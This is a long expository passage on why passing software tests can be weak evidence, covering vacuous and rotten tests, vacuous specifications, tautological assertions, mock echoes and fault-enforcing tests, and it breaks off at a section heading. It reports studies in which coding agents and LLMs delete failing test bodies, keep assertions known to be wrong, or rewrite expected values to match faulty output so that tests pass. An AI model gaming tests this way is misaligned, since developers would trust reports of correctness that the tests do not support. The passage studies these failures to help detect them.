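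Worrall's *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013) argues that even here the order in time doesn't matter in itself. Marc Lange's variation, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports a limited version of that claim. If the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, both people's predictions for the next one seem about equally good, because anyone can see the pattern. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober likewise argue that a theory's history is useful only when a reader can't directly compare how well competing theories fit the data and how simple they are. A developer who can see that a test suite covers every combination of text types has less reason to ask how the agent chose its inputs.

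The date is therefore only a clue. What matters is whether the author would have chosen a different criterion if the output had been different. Let *y* be the output and *g*(*y*) the criterion the author would set after seeing it. Then

*f* = P( *y* meets *g*(*y*) | the code is faulty )

If *g* is the same for every output, faulty code has to meet a criterion that was not fitted to it. If *g*(*y*) always accepts *y*, then *f* is 1. An author who looks at the output but works out the expected value from the specification has a constant *g*, so seeing the output does no harm by itself. However, nobody else can observe which criterion the author would have chosen for a different output. A test with an early date, or an author who had no access to the output, gives outsiders some evidence that the criterion did not depend on the output.

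### A late criterion and an early one

Suppose a tester joins a project after `equals` is finished, receives only Apache's one-sentence description, and writes tests without running or reading the function. The output could not have influenced these tests, so a pass is as strong evidence as it would be if the tester had written them first. Under the definition above, they aren't post-hoc criteria.

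A tester can easily lose this protection by reading the code, since a capable reader can work out what it will return. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the model received the faulty function's code and wrote an assertion that matched its behaviour. The protection also disappears if someone else later discards the tester's failing tests, because the choice of which tests to keep then depends on the output, even though the tester didn't use it to write them.

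A criterion chosen before the result can depend on it just as much if the person choosing it can guess what the result will be. A contractor who knows that a translation program garbles accented letters could propose, before anyone runs it, to test it only on English text. Changing the program's output afterwards would not change the criterion, so *g* looks constant. In this case we should ask whether the contractor would have proposed a different criterion if they had expected a different output. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, uses the term "pre-hacking" for a similar practice in science, in which researchers announce their analysis in advance but choose it to get the result they want.

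Tests written before the code can also match faulty code without any such motive, if they share its author's misunderstandings. Suppose three quarters of an agent's faults come from misreadings that its tests share, and the tests miss 20% of the rest. Faulty code then passes with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8, and a pass raises the developer's probability that the code is correct from 0.6 to only 0.64. Asking whether the criterion would have changed with the output is a useful check, but it misses errors that affect both. The probability that faulty code passes accounts for both problems.

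How much it helps to choose a criterion before seeing the result also depends on how much choice the author had. The Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path* points out that if every reasonable analysis gives the same answer, choosing one after seeing the data makes no difference. If reasonable analyses give different answers, committing to an arbitrary one in advance hides those differences. In software, Apache's description of `equals` leaves no real choice about what it should return for two equal texts, so a test that follows the description gains little from being written early. A request for a "fast" web page leaves a lot of choice. Picking a threshold at random beforehand would protect against fitting it to the result, but the test might still measure the wrong thing.

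### Evidence from preregistration

Scientists have faced a similar problem when a hypothesis based on the results is presented as if it had come before them. The psychologist Norbert Kerr called this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". *HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) offers survey data suggesting that at least some forms are both widespread and widely seen as inappropriate. *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) compares the practice to a Texan who shoots at a barn, paints targets around the bullet holes, and claims to be a good shot. A coding agent does something close to this if it reports that all tests pass without mentioning that it copied the expected values from the program.

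Whether HARKing has damaged science is less clear. Kerr conceded that whether its harms outweigh its benefits was a complex question for research. Rubin reviewed twelve harms that Kerr had proposed and found it premature to blame HARKing for the low replication rate of published findings. Some of the proposed harms lacked evidence, and the arguments for others left out the protection that peer review and open data provide.

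Mohseni argues that HARKing can even make published findings more reliable, if the hypotheses researchers choose after seeing data are more plausible than the ones they choose beforehand. Similarly, code that passes a weak test can be more likely to be correct than code that passes a better one, if it was more likely to be correct before testing. If code starts with a 0.9 chance of being correct, passing the weak test with *f* at 0.8 adds only 0.01, but the resulting 0.91 is still higher than the 0.88 that code starting at 0.6 reaches with the much better test.

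Clinical trials offer a more direct comparison, because researchers began to register their main measure of success publicly. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

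Earlier researchers had more freedom to measure several outcomes and emphasise the most successful one. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a main outcome, while all 25 later papers did.

Other things changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say that their study cannot show that registration caused the decline. They found little sign that later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a further benefit. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Because all the later trials in the sample were registered and none of the earlier ones were, comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of registration from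 the effects of other changes over time.

Another reason for doubt is that some trials were registered late. Twelve of the 25 later trials began before 1997, when the law that created the registry was passed, so their investigators must have registered after starting. Late registration does no harm if the investigators have not yet seen how the treatment groups compare, just as a late test does no harm if its author hasn't seen the output. But investigators can register before publication and still have seen that comparison.

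Comparing outcomes within the later trials avoids the problem of changes over time. Only two of the 25 succeeded on their declared main outcome, but 12 reported a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. Researchers in 12 to 14 of the trials thus had at least one positive result they could have presented as the main one. That is 48% to 56% of the trials, close to the 57% success rate before 2000. Some of the other benefits may be real, since a drug can fail on the main outcome and still help in another way.

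## Tests that cannot fail

A test whose expected value was copied from the code's output can still fail later, if a change to the code alters that output. Some tests can't fail even then, because they never make a comparison that could fail. Faulty code passes them unless it crashes.

Researchers find tests that cannot fail by replacing a function with a stub, a version that does nothing or returns a fixed value, and rerunning the function's tests. A test that still passes is vacuous.

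### How a test comes to check nothing

The simplest case is a test with no assertion. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, found one in Apache Commons Codec, a Java library that can match names that sound alike. In shortened form:

```java
String[][] data = { {"Meyer", "Müller"}, {"Meyer", "Mayr"} };
for (String[] pair : data) {
    boolean same = encoder.isEncodeEqual(pair[1], pair[0]);
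}
```

The test computes `same` but never checks it. Every pair was supposed to match, but the first did not, and nobody noticed until the researchers added the missing assertion. Programmers sometimes leave out assertions on purpose, to check only that the code runs without crashing, and call the result a smoke test.

An assertion also has no effect if the program never reaches it. Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, give this example from Sentinel, a library by Alibaba:

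```java
for (WindowWrap<MetricBucket> wrap : list) {
    assertTrue(windowWraps.contains(wrap));
}
```

The list is always empty, so the loop never runs. In a similar test from Apache Flink, a data-processing system, the assertions are inside an `if` whose condition is never true.

A test can also catch an exception and ignore it. Apache Commons Collections has an iterator that does not support adding items, so its `add` method must throw an exception. The test of this was:

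```java
try {
    it.add(value);
} catch (Exception ex) {}
```

The test passes whether `add` throws an exception or does nothing. Vera-Pérez and colleagues repaired it by calling `fail()` after `add`, so that the test fails if `add` throws no exception. The equivalent code in Python can hide more failures, because `except Exception: pass` also catches the error that a failing assertion raises.

Some assertions do run but set a bound that any plausible value meets:

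```python
assert len(intervals) >= 0
```

*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) notes that a model asked to insert checks into a correct program may write one that cannot fail, such as a check that a list's length is not negative. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open-weight model, scored 0.63 for writing assertions that hold on correct programs, but 0.26 for writing ones that also reject faulty variants.

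Finally, a test can stop before it reaches its assertions, as another one in Flink does:

```java
if (!comp1.supportsSerializationWithKeyNormalization()) {
    return;
}
```

The condition is always true, so the test always returns here. Test frameworks usually list officially skipped tests separately, but they count an early return as a pass. Deleting the body of a failing test has the same effect, and *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which LLMs did this to make tests pass. These tests all pass because, as *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) points out, test software commonly assumes that a test has passed if it has not reported a failure.

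### Rotten green tests

Programmers call a passing test green. *Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "rotten green test" for a passing test that contains assertions but runs none of them. Delplanque and colleagues consider such a test worse than no test, because the function it calls counts as covered, so nobody sees that it needs testing.

Their main example comes from Pharo, a programming language. The test writes a collection as text, splits it at the commas, and checks each piece. Its author had misunderstood how Pharo writes text, so the text stayed empty and there were no pieces to check. Somebody reported the problem in February 2013, but the report was closed without action, and the test was still there at the end of 2017.

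Detecting rotten tests takes two kinds of analysis. A tool first checks whether the test's code contains an assertion, either directly or through a helper function. It then runs the test and records whether an assertion executes. Both steps are necessary because the code alone doesn't show which lines will run, and a run alone can't distinguish a rotten test from a smoke test, which also executes no assertions.

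In a larger study under the same title, Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2019) applied this method to 19,905 tests from mature Pharo projects and found 294 rotten ones, or 1.5%. Martinez and colleagues built a similar tool for Java and found 427 rotten tests in 26 of 67 popular projects. In 253 of these, an assertion was in a branch that did not run. Another 48 returned early, 16 used an assertion written to always fail, such as `assertTrue(false)`, and the remaining 110 had other causes, such as an empty loop.

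These counts include some tests that work. The Java tool flags a test if even one assertion does not run, even if others do. The Streamex project has a test with separate assertions for Java 9 and for other versions, so only one set can run at a time. A test in Pharo's code browser has an assertion that always fails, deliberately placed after a call that should raise an error. The assertion runs only if the error does not occur, so the test can fail when it should.

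### Vacuous specifications

In formal verification, a tool proves that a design or program meets a written specification in every possible case. Such a proof covers far more than a test, but it too can succeed for an empty reason. Suppose a hardware designer requires that every request eventually receive a grant. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this is

AG(*request* → AF *grant*)

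where AG means "always" and AF means "eventually", whichever course events take. *LASA* (2025) repeats the standard observation that a system in which nobody ever sends a request satisfies this formula. The condition never arises, so the promise about grants is never put to use. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction.

Beer and colleagues at IBM introduced a way to detect vacuous, or trivially valid, formulas. According to a passage quoted in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first verification runs at IBM, and this always pointed to a real problem. "Always" may be too strong, since Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers in other studies did not consider every vacuous result a problem.

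Detection works by strengthening the formula and checking it again. Replacing "AF *grant*" with "false" gives

AG(*request* → false)

which holds only if no request ever occurs. If the system satisfies this version too, the original result was vacuous. Beer's algorithm handled a restricted set of formulas, and, as Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, recount, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the approach to more expressive ones.

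Commercial tools now include such checks. JasperGold, a hardware verification tool, checks whether each assertion's condition can ever occur, and *Verify the Verifier* (2026) uses this check to screen LLM-written assertions. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists several causes of vacuous proofs, including a wrong signal name in the condition.

Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem in mathematics, because any conclusion follows from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a project that translates published theorems into a form that a computer can check. The project's vacuity check replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and tests whether the proof still works. The developers added this check because a contradiction between two assumptions in the formal version of a theorem about the zeros of Fresnel integrals at first went undetected.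 The formal version had looked faithful when translated back into ordinary language.

A software specification usually consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result. Every program satisfies the postcondition "true". *Re:Form* (2025) shows a less obvious version, postconditions that end in `|| true` ("or true") and so hold regardless of what comes before it.

Estimates of how often LLMs write specifications like this vary widely. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java functions that a verifier had accepted and found that 22.7% had no postcondition. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method with Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of small programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. *VerusEval* (Wang,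 Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found an impossible precondition or an always-true postcondition in only 104 of 7,081 accepted programs, or 1.5%.

Much of the difference comes from how researchers prompt the models. The example in the prompt that Vempaty and colleagues reused had no postcondition and instead put the expected results into runtime checks, which the verifier assumes instead of proving. The models followed this example. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame reporting only the acceptance rate, not the method itself. In the Java study, 33.5% and 35.7% of specifications from two prompting methods had no postcondition, compared with 2.6% from a third. The problem is not limited to LLMs, since the figures for two older tools that use no LLM were 16.7% and 21.2%.

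Even when few specifications are trivial, the rest may be inadequate. In Wang and colleagues' study, only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed all the checks of meaning. In one example, a function should return the shortest list in a collection, but the postcondition constrains only the length of the result, so a list of the right length that isn't in the collection would satisfy it.

### Replacing a function with a stub

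*Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that the test suites coding agents rely on have no automatic check for vacuity. But replacing functions with stubs is close to one, and researchers were doing it before coding agents existed. Like the check on AG(*request* → AF *grant*), this method changes one part to test whether the verdict changes.

Vera-Pérez and colleagues studied 28,808 functions in 21 Java projects. The projects' tests executed all of these functions. The researchers' tool removed the body of one function at a time, substituting a fixed return value where one was needed, and then ran the tests. For 2,540 functions, or 9%, no test failed. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects.

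One such function, in Apache Commons IO, copies data to two outputs, and its test checked that they were the same. With the function's body removed, both outputs were empty, so they still matched. The maintainers accepted a correction that compares each output with the expected data.

Removing a function's entire body can reveal gaps in testing that smaller changes miss. In jsoup, a library for reading web pages, researchers made 69 small changes to one function, and the tests failed every time because the program crashed. When they removed the function's entire body, nothing crashed and no test failed. Developers from three projects reviewed 101 functions with this kind of gap alongside the researchers, and considered only 30 worth more testing.

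### Coding agents compared with human testers

Pasternak and colleagues used stubs to compare tests written by coding agents with tests written by people. They collected 240 open-source projects of up to 10,000 lines of code, 80 each in Python, C++ and Rust. They renamed parts of the code and removed most of the documentation to make it harder for models to recall the original tests. They then deleted the human tests and asked three agents to write new ones: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cursor with Grok 4.6.

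The agents could run their tests but had no internet access and could not change the code under test. They had to finish with every test passing. The instructions also prohibited tests that assert nothing or only check that a call raises no error.

To measure vacuity, the researchers replaced every function body with a stub. Let *A* be the tests that pass on the original code, and *Sens* the tests in *A* that fail, hang or crash with the stubs in place. The vacuous-test rate is

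*R* = |*A* \ *Sens*| / |*A*|

so if 100 tests pass on the original code and 88 of them stop passing with the stubs, the rate is 12%. The average rates were:

| Projects | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 10.1% | 7.4% | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| C++ | 14.5% | 14.8% | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| Rust | 15.2% | 14.5% | 11.4% | 13.2% |
| All | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

Within the same projects, the agents' average rate of vacuous tests was 0.5 percentage points lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 points lower to 2.6 points higher. Codex had a lower rate than people in every language, while Claude Code had a higher one. Vacuous tests are an old problem, and these agents wrote them at about the same rate as people, even though they had instructions to avoid the most obvious kind.

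Even when the rates are similar, a reviewer may have more vacuous tests to find, because some agents write far more tests than people do. Claude Code wrote an average of 219 tests per C++ project, while people wrote 49. Multiplying these by the average rates gives roughly 32 vacuous tests per project for Claude Code and five for people.

The agents did clearly better on mutation score, the share of small deliberate faults that make at least one test fail:

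| Projects | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 74.6% | 68.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% |
| Small (up to 1,000 lines) | 86.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
| Medium (1,000 to 5,000) | 81.7% | 78.6% | 73.1% | 61.6% |
| Large (5,000 to 10,000) | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| All | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |

This lead shrinks as projects grow. From small to large projects, Codex's score fell by 29 points and the human score by 11, which left Codex slightly behind people on large projects. Claude Code stayed well ahead, partly because it wrote so many tests. Its tests covered an average of 2.2 lines of code each, compared with 8.5 for human tests and 11.6 for Codex's.

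Codex's vacuous-test rate hardly changed over the same range, from 8.3% on small projects to 7.9% on large ones, so it did not reflect the decline. This is partly because Codex's tests executed 93.5% of the lines in small projects but only 75.5% in large ones. Even if every test in a suite is good, the suite can leave a quarter of the program unexecuted.

A high mutation score also doesn't mean the expected values are right, and the same study found agents keeping assertions they had recognised as wrong.

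### What a do-nothing replacement misses

A stub is only one wrong version of a function, and an unusually easy one to detect. Suppose `parse_price("12.50")` should return 12.5. The table shows four tests, each run against a stub that returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and against a faulty version that ignores the decimal point and returns 1250.

| What the test does with the result | Stub returning `None` | Faulty version returning 1250 |
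|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Passes | Passes |
| `assert price is not None` | Fails | Passes |
| `assert price >= 0` | Crashes | Passes |
| `assert price == 12.5` | Fails | Fails |

The last test is the only one that detects the fault, even though only the first counts as vacuous. The assertion `price is not None` accepts almost any wrong price. When the stub returns `None`, the test with `price >= 0` fails only because Python cannot compare `None` with a number. Similarly, `assert len(intervals) >= 0` fails on that stub because Python cannot take the length of `None`, so it isn't counted as vacuous even though it would pass for any list.

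The measured rate also depends on the stub. Some of the stubs that Pasternak and colleagues used for C++ and Rust raise an error when called, so a test with no assertion crashes and counts as sensitive. The rate can therefore miss even the simplest vacuous tests.

Stubs can also make a good test look vacuous. A test that checks that `StringUtils.equals` returns false for "abc" and "abd" is correct, but it still passes if the stub always returns false. Vera-Pérez and colleagues reduced this problem by trying both true and false as stubs for functions that return one or the other, and counting a function as untested only if the tests passed both times. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) calls a function "partially tested" if the tests fail for only one of the two stubs.

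Running a test against both a stub that always returns true and one that always returns false still doesn't show whether the test expects the right answer. The fault-enforcing test of `equals` expects false for two equal texts, so it fails against the stub that always returns true. It therefore counts as a working test even though it expects the wrong answer.

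## Tautological assertions

An assertion is tautological if its expected and observed values come from the same source. Unlike a test with no working assertion, the test does compare two values each time it runs. But a fault in the shared source makes both values wrong in the same way, so the assertion still passes.

Some writers use "tautological" more broadly. Zilberfeld (2026), in *Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken*, applies it to an AI-written test of a function that checks whether a payment card has expired. The function wrongly treats cards as expired from the second day of their last month, and the test expects `True` for a September card on 16 September. That expected value is hard-coded, so it would stay the same if somebody fixed the function. In the narrower sense, a tautological assertion gets its expected value while the test runs, either from the code itself, from a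 copy of the code, or from something the test gave the code to return.

Suppose an online shop charges €5 for delivery on orders under €50 and delivers larger orders free. Its code has a fault at exactly €50:

```python
FREE_FROM = 50
CHARGE = 5

def total(goods):
    if goods <= FREE_FROM:       # the rule requires <
        return goods + CHARGE
    return goods
```

An order of €50 should cost €50, but `total(50)` returns 55. The assertion `total(50) == 50` would reveal the fault.

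### A value compared with itself

The simplest tautology calls the function twice:

```python
assert total(50) == total(50)
```

This assertion compares 55 with 55, and after the function is fixed it would compare 50 with 50. It fails only if the function crashes or returns different results for the same input, for instance because it keeps data from the previous order. Programmers sometimes want to check for that. Comparing an object with itself can also be a reasonable test of its `equals` method, and Randoop uses this check to find faults.

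Self-comparison is harder to spot when one object has two names:

```python
expected = basket
apply_discount(basket)
assert basket == expected
```

In Python, the first line doesn't copy the basket. If `apply_discount` changes the prices inside it, `expected` changes too, and the test passes no matter what discount the function applies.

Proofs can have the same defect. In *agentic testing* (September 2026), Dan Luu asked coding agents to implement Zstd, a format for compressing data, and varied the testing method they were told to use. Agents with Verus, a tool for proving properties of programs, often wrote proofs whose conclusion repeated the assumptions. One of them, in shortened form, was:

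```
requires  0 < a <= window,  0 < b <= window
ensures   0 < b <= window,  0 < a <= window
```

Such a proof is valid, but it would be equally valid for any program.

### Copied formulas and second versions

A test can also work out the expected value with the same formula as the code:

```python
for goods in [20, 50, 80]:
    expected = goods + 5 if goods <= 50 else goods
    assert total(goods) == expected
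```

The copy includes the fault, so the test expects 55 for an order of €50 and passes. *The Problem With Your AI Tests*, a post on the programmer Michael Bromley's website, warns that such a test "will always pass — even if both are wrong". This is true of faults already present when the author copied the formula. But the copy doesn't change when the original does, so the test fails if somebody later alters the charge or the limit by mistake, and also if somebody corrects `<=` to `<`.

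A formula in a test is not a defect in itself. If the author had written `goods < 50` from the shop's rule, without following the code, the same test would have exposed the fault. Differential testing, which compares two versions of a program in this way, works only if the versions don't share their mistakes.

Luu's agents rarely achieved that. Of 160 runs in which they were told to use differential testing, 135 did something resembling it, but none produced two full implementations. The agents generally wrote the same thing twice in the places where a comparison might have caught a fault, so both versions had the same fault. This method ranked third-worst for correctness among those Luu tried, although Luu cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking.

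An extreme case in Bromley's post is a test that defines its own version of the function and never imports the original:

```python
def total(goods):
    return goods + 5 if goods <= 50 else goods

assert total(20) == 25
```

This test never runs the shop's code, so it would pass even if somebody deleted that code. A coverage report can reveal the problem by showing that none of the code ran.

### Shared constants and helpers

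Tests often import a constant from the code they check:

```python
from shop import total, CHARGE
assert total(20) == 20 + CHARGE
```

If somebody types 500 instead of 5 for the charge, both sides of the assertion become 520 and the test passes. Writing the test this way still makes sense when a shop changes its delivery charge often, because it checks that the code adds the charge to small orders, whatever the amount. The developer can check the amount itself in one separate test with a fixed number.

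The shared part can also be a function. tianpan.co's *The Test the Agent Wrote That Tests Nothing* (2026) uses the term "assertion laundering" for a test that computes its expected value with the same helper as the code under test. For example:

```python
assert export_order("order-1") == to_json(order_1)
```

If `export_order` and the test's expected value both use `to_json`, and `to_json` drops the last item of every order, the item is missing from both sides of the assertion. According to tianpan.co, a test like this cannot fail "unless the language itself breaks". That is true only if `export_order` does nothing except call `to_json`. If it first has to find the order in a database and finds the wrong one, the test fails.

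### Mock echoes

Mocks create a tautology when a test tells a mock what to return and then checks for the same value. An example from *The Problem With Your AI Tests*, translated into Python and shortened, is:

```python
ada = Customer(name="Ada", email="ada@test.com")
customers.find = Mock(return_value=ada)

result = orders.customer_for("order-1")

assert result.name == ada.name
assert result.email == ada.email
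```

In a mock echo, a test compares a mock's return value with itself. For example, an order service calls the customer service's `find` function to look up who placed order 1. The test replaces `find` with a mock that always returns Ada's details. The order service returns those details, and the test checks them against the details the mock was given.

The value does travel through the order service, so the test can catch faulty wiring between the two parts. It fails if the order service forgets to return the customer or puts the email address in the name field. It doesn't notice if the order service asks for the wrong customer, because the mock returns Ada for any customer number. If order 1 belongs to customer 7, one more line closes that gap:

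```python
customers.find.assert_called_once_with("customer-7")
```

The test still can't show whether the real customer service would find Ada.

A test that uses a mock is not tautological if the code does some work on the mocked value. Suppose a mock of a price list returns €20 and the test checks that the order costs €25 with delivery. The mock supplies only an input, and the expected answer comes from the shop's rule. But a test can also mock the function it is meant to check, so that only the mock runs. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) cite a developer's complaint about AI-written test suites that do this.

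### Whether tautological tests are worthless

According to the instructions for an AI reviewer in Bromley's post, a test that constructs a value and then asserts it "tells you nothing about the system". The shop example shows where this is true. The table gives each test's result on five versions of the code. The last row is an ordinary test whose expected answer comes from the shop's rule.

| Test | Present code, wrong at €50 | Repaired code | Present code with a charge of 500 | Code that never adds the charge | Stub returning `None` |
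|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total(50) == total(50)` | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Test with its own `total` | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `total(20) == 20 + CHARGE` | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Copied formula, for 20, 50 and 80 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| `total(50) == 50` | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The self-comparison and the test with its own `total` don't check the price. The test with the imported constant detects a missing charge but not a wrong one, so a pass is good evidence that the function adds the charge to a €20 order.

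The test with the copied formula detects every harmful change in the table, which makes it a good regression test. But at €50 it passes with the existing fault and fails once the fault is repaired, so there it is a fault-enforcing test.

Only the self-comparison and the test with its own `total` pass on the stub and count as vacuous. The rates Pasternak and colleagues measured therefore leave out other tautological assertions, including mock echoes.

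### How often agents use mocks

Nobody appears to have counted mock echoes on a large scale, but Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, counted mocks. They examined 1,254,878 commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025, in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects that had configuration files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. A commit counted as an agent's if an agent was listed as its author or co-author. It counted as adding a mock if it added a new name to a test file and that name contained a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". A manual check of 100 such commits found that 94 did add mocks.

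Agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that touched tests (3,934 of 11,035), compared with 26% of all other commits that touched tests. Part of this gap reflects which projects use agents most. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for others, which Hora and Robbes class as a small effect. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, which they class as negligible.

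A commit with many tests also has more chances to include a mock, and the study did not adjust for size. Milanese and colleagues compared individual Java tests of the same length within the same project and found no clear difference. The odds that a new test created a mock were 0.85 times as high in agent-supported pull requests as in human-authored ones (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.19). Their count leaves out mocks shared by a whole group of tests, and the languages differ between the studies, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

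Agents may also use mocks because a project tells them to. Home Assistant, a home automation system, instructs agents to mock external services, and 61 of the 87 test commits agents made there added mocks. Browser-use, a tool that lets AI systems operate a web browser, tells agents never to mock anything except the LLM. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits with mocks in that project, two of which seemed to break the rule.

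The study therefore shows that agents have a moderate habit of adding mocks in these languages. It doesn't show that the tests are empty, because a name containing "mock" can appear in either a mock echo or a careful test of what happens when a payment fails. Hora and Robbes leave the quality of the tests to future work, but they warn that a test can keep passing after its mock has stopped matching the real service.

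### Test smells

Researchers have also compared agents' tests with human ones by counting test smells, which are patterns that make test code hard to understand or maintain. In *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, Milanese, Vitale and colleagues (2026) examined 6,582 pull requests that involved an agent and 3,122 that did not. They looked for ten smells and found only negligible differences.

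In the later Java study, Milanese and colleagues used a tool that detects 21 smells. Agent-supported pull requests that only added tests increased the number of smells slightly less than human-authored ones did, while those that modified tests increased it more. Both differences were borderline, and neither appeared in the comparison of individual tests.

These studies provide little evidence about tautologies. None of the ten smells in the earlier study depends on where an expected value came from, and avoiding one of them may even encourage tautologies. A "Magic Number Test" contains an unexplained number, as in `total(20) == 25`. Replacing 25 with `20 + CHARGE` removes the smell but also stops the test from detecting a wrong charge.

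### Finding tautologies by reading the code

Some tautologies are visible in the text of a test. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code without running it, has a rule against comparisons such as `x === x`. The rule covers only operators such as `===`, so it misses `expect(x).toBe(x)`, which also compares `x` with itself. A plug-in for the test framework Jest adds a rule that reports tests with no `expect` call, but this test has one. A rule for assertions has to compare the two expressions inside them, and even then it misses cases where two names refer to the same object.

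Large surveys of agents' tests rely on similar rules. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) sorted the assertions in 204,673 test files into strong and weak, mostly by the assertion's name. They rated 85.37% of agents' assertions and 88.1% of human ones as strong. Their rules count every `assertEquals` as strong, which would include a tautology such as `assertEquals(total(50), total(50))`.

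Banik and colleagues searched for patterns in 86,156 changes that agents made to test files, and found weak or no checks in 80.2% of them. This figure doesn't measure tautologies. It includes changes to files that may already have had good assertions elsewhere. It also counts a test as strong if it uses an equality check, even when the test only confirms that a mock returns the value it was set up to return. Banik and colleagues acknowledge that finding an equality check doesn't show that it checks the right property.

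A more thorough method traces both values back to their sources. For the mock echo, it would work as follows:

1. Start with the two sides of the assertion, `result.name` and `ada.name`.
2. Follow `result` back through `orders.customer_for` to the call to `customers.find`.
3. Recognise that the test has replaced `find` with a mock, and follow the mock's return value to `ada`.
4. Report that both sides lead to the same object.

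The same procedure catches the test that imports the constant, since both sides of its assertion trace back to `CHARGE`. It also catches the test with its own `total`, since neither side traces back to the shop's code.

However, a test can be useful even when both sides of its assertion come from the same source. In `decode(encode(text)) == text`, both sides come from `text`, but the test checks that decoding undoes encoding. It can still miss a mistake that the encoder and decoder share.

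Tracing also misses the copied formula, because the expected value leads back only to numbers and operators in the test file, not to the shop's code. A tool could look for similar formulas, but the delivery rule is so simple that two programmers working independently would probably write almost the same line. If the test contains only the number 55, tracing can't show whether the author copied it from the program's output or worked it out.

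An AI reviewer can look for similarities between tests and code that fixed rules miss. Bromley instructs it to find tautologies, weak assertions, missing edge cases and tests that repeat the code's logic. In one project, a version of this review flagged problems in 30% of pull requests, but the post doesn't say how many of each type there were or how many warnings were wrong. A reviewer who sees only the code and the test can notice that both use `goods <= 50`, but needs the shop's rule to know that both are wrong.

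## Tests that record a fault as correct behaviour

The test `assert total(50) == 55` is fault-enforcing because it requires a €50 order to cost €55, when it should cost €50. The test is neither vacuous nor tautological, since it runs the shop's code, compares the result with a fixed number, and fails on a stub.

An LLM can write 55 as the expected value without meaning to hide anything. It can work out from the code that `total(50)` returns 55, or it can expect 50, see the test fail, and change the number to 55.

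### The generate-run-repair loop

LLM-based test generators commonly work in a loop, and a coding agent told to finish with passing tests can easily end up doing the same:

1. The model reads the code under test and picks an input, such as an order of €50.
2. It predicts the result and writes the prediction into an assertion.
3. The generator runs the test.
4. If the test passes, the generator keeps it.
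5. If the test fails, the model sees the error message and revises the test. After a set number of attempts, the generator discards any test that still fails.

The fault can enter the test at step 2. The model follows the code. Because 50 satisfies `goods <= 50`, it adds the charge and predicts 55. The test passes the first time, so nobody has a reason to look at it again.

The fault can also enter at step 5. Suppose the model bases a test on how free-delivery offers usually work and sets the expected value to 50. The test fails with a message such as `assert 55 == 50`, which shows that a value of 55 would make it pass. The model may then change the expected value to 55, or it may switch to an order of €60, where the code is right. If it does neither, the generator discards the test. No test with an expected value of 50 remains in any of these cases, which is why the loop can't catch faults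 already in the code.

Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, trace the problem to how these tools are designed. Charoosaei and colleagues name two causes: the model may mistake faulty behaviour for intended behaviour, and the generator accepts only passing tests. Their experiment can't show how much each cause contributes, because its generator also revised tests until they passed. Studies that don't repair failing assertions isolate the effect of the model reading the code.

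### The effect of reading faulty code

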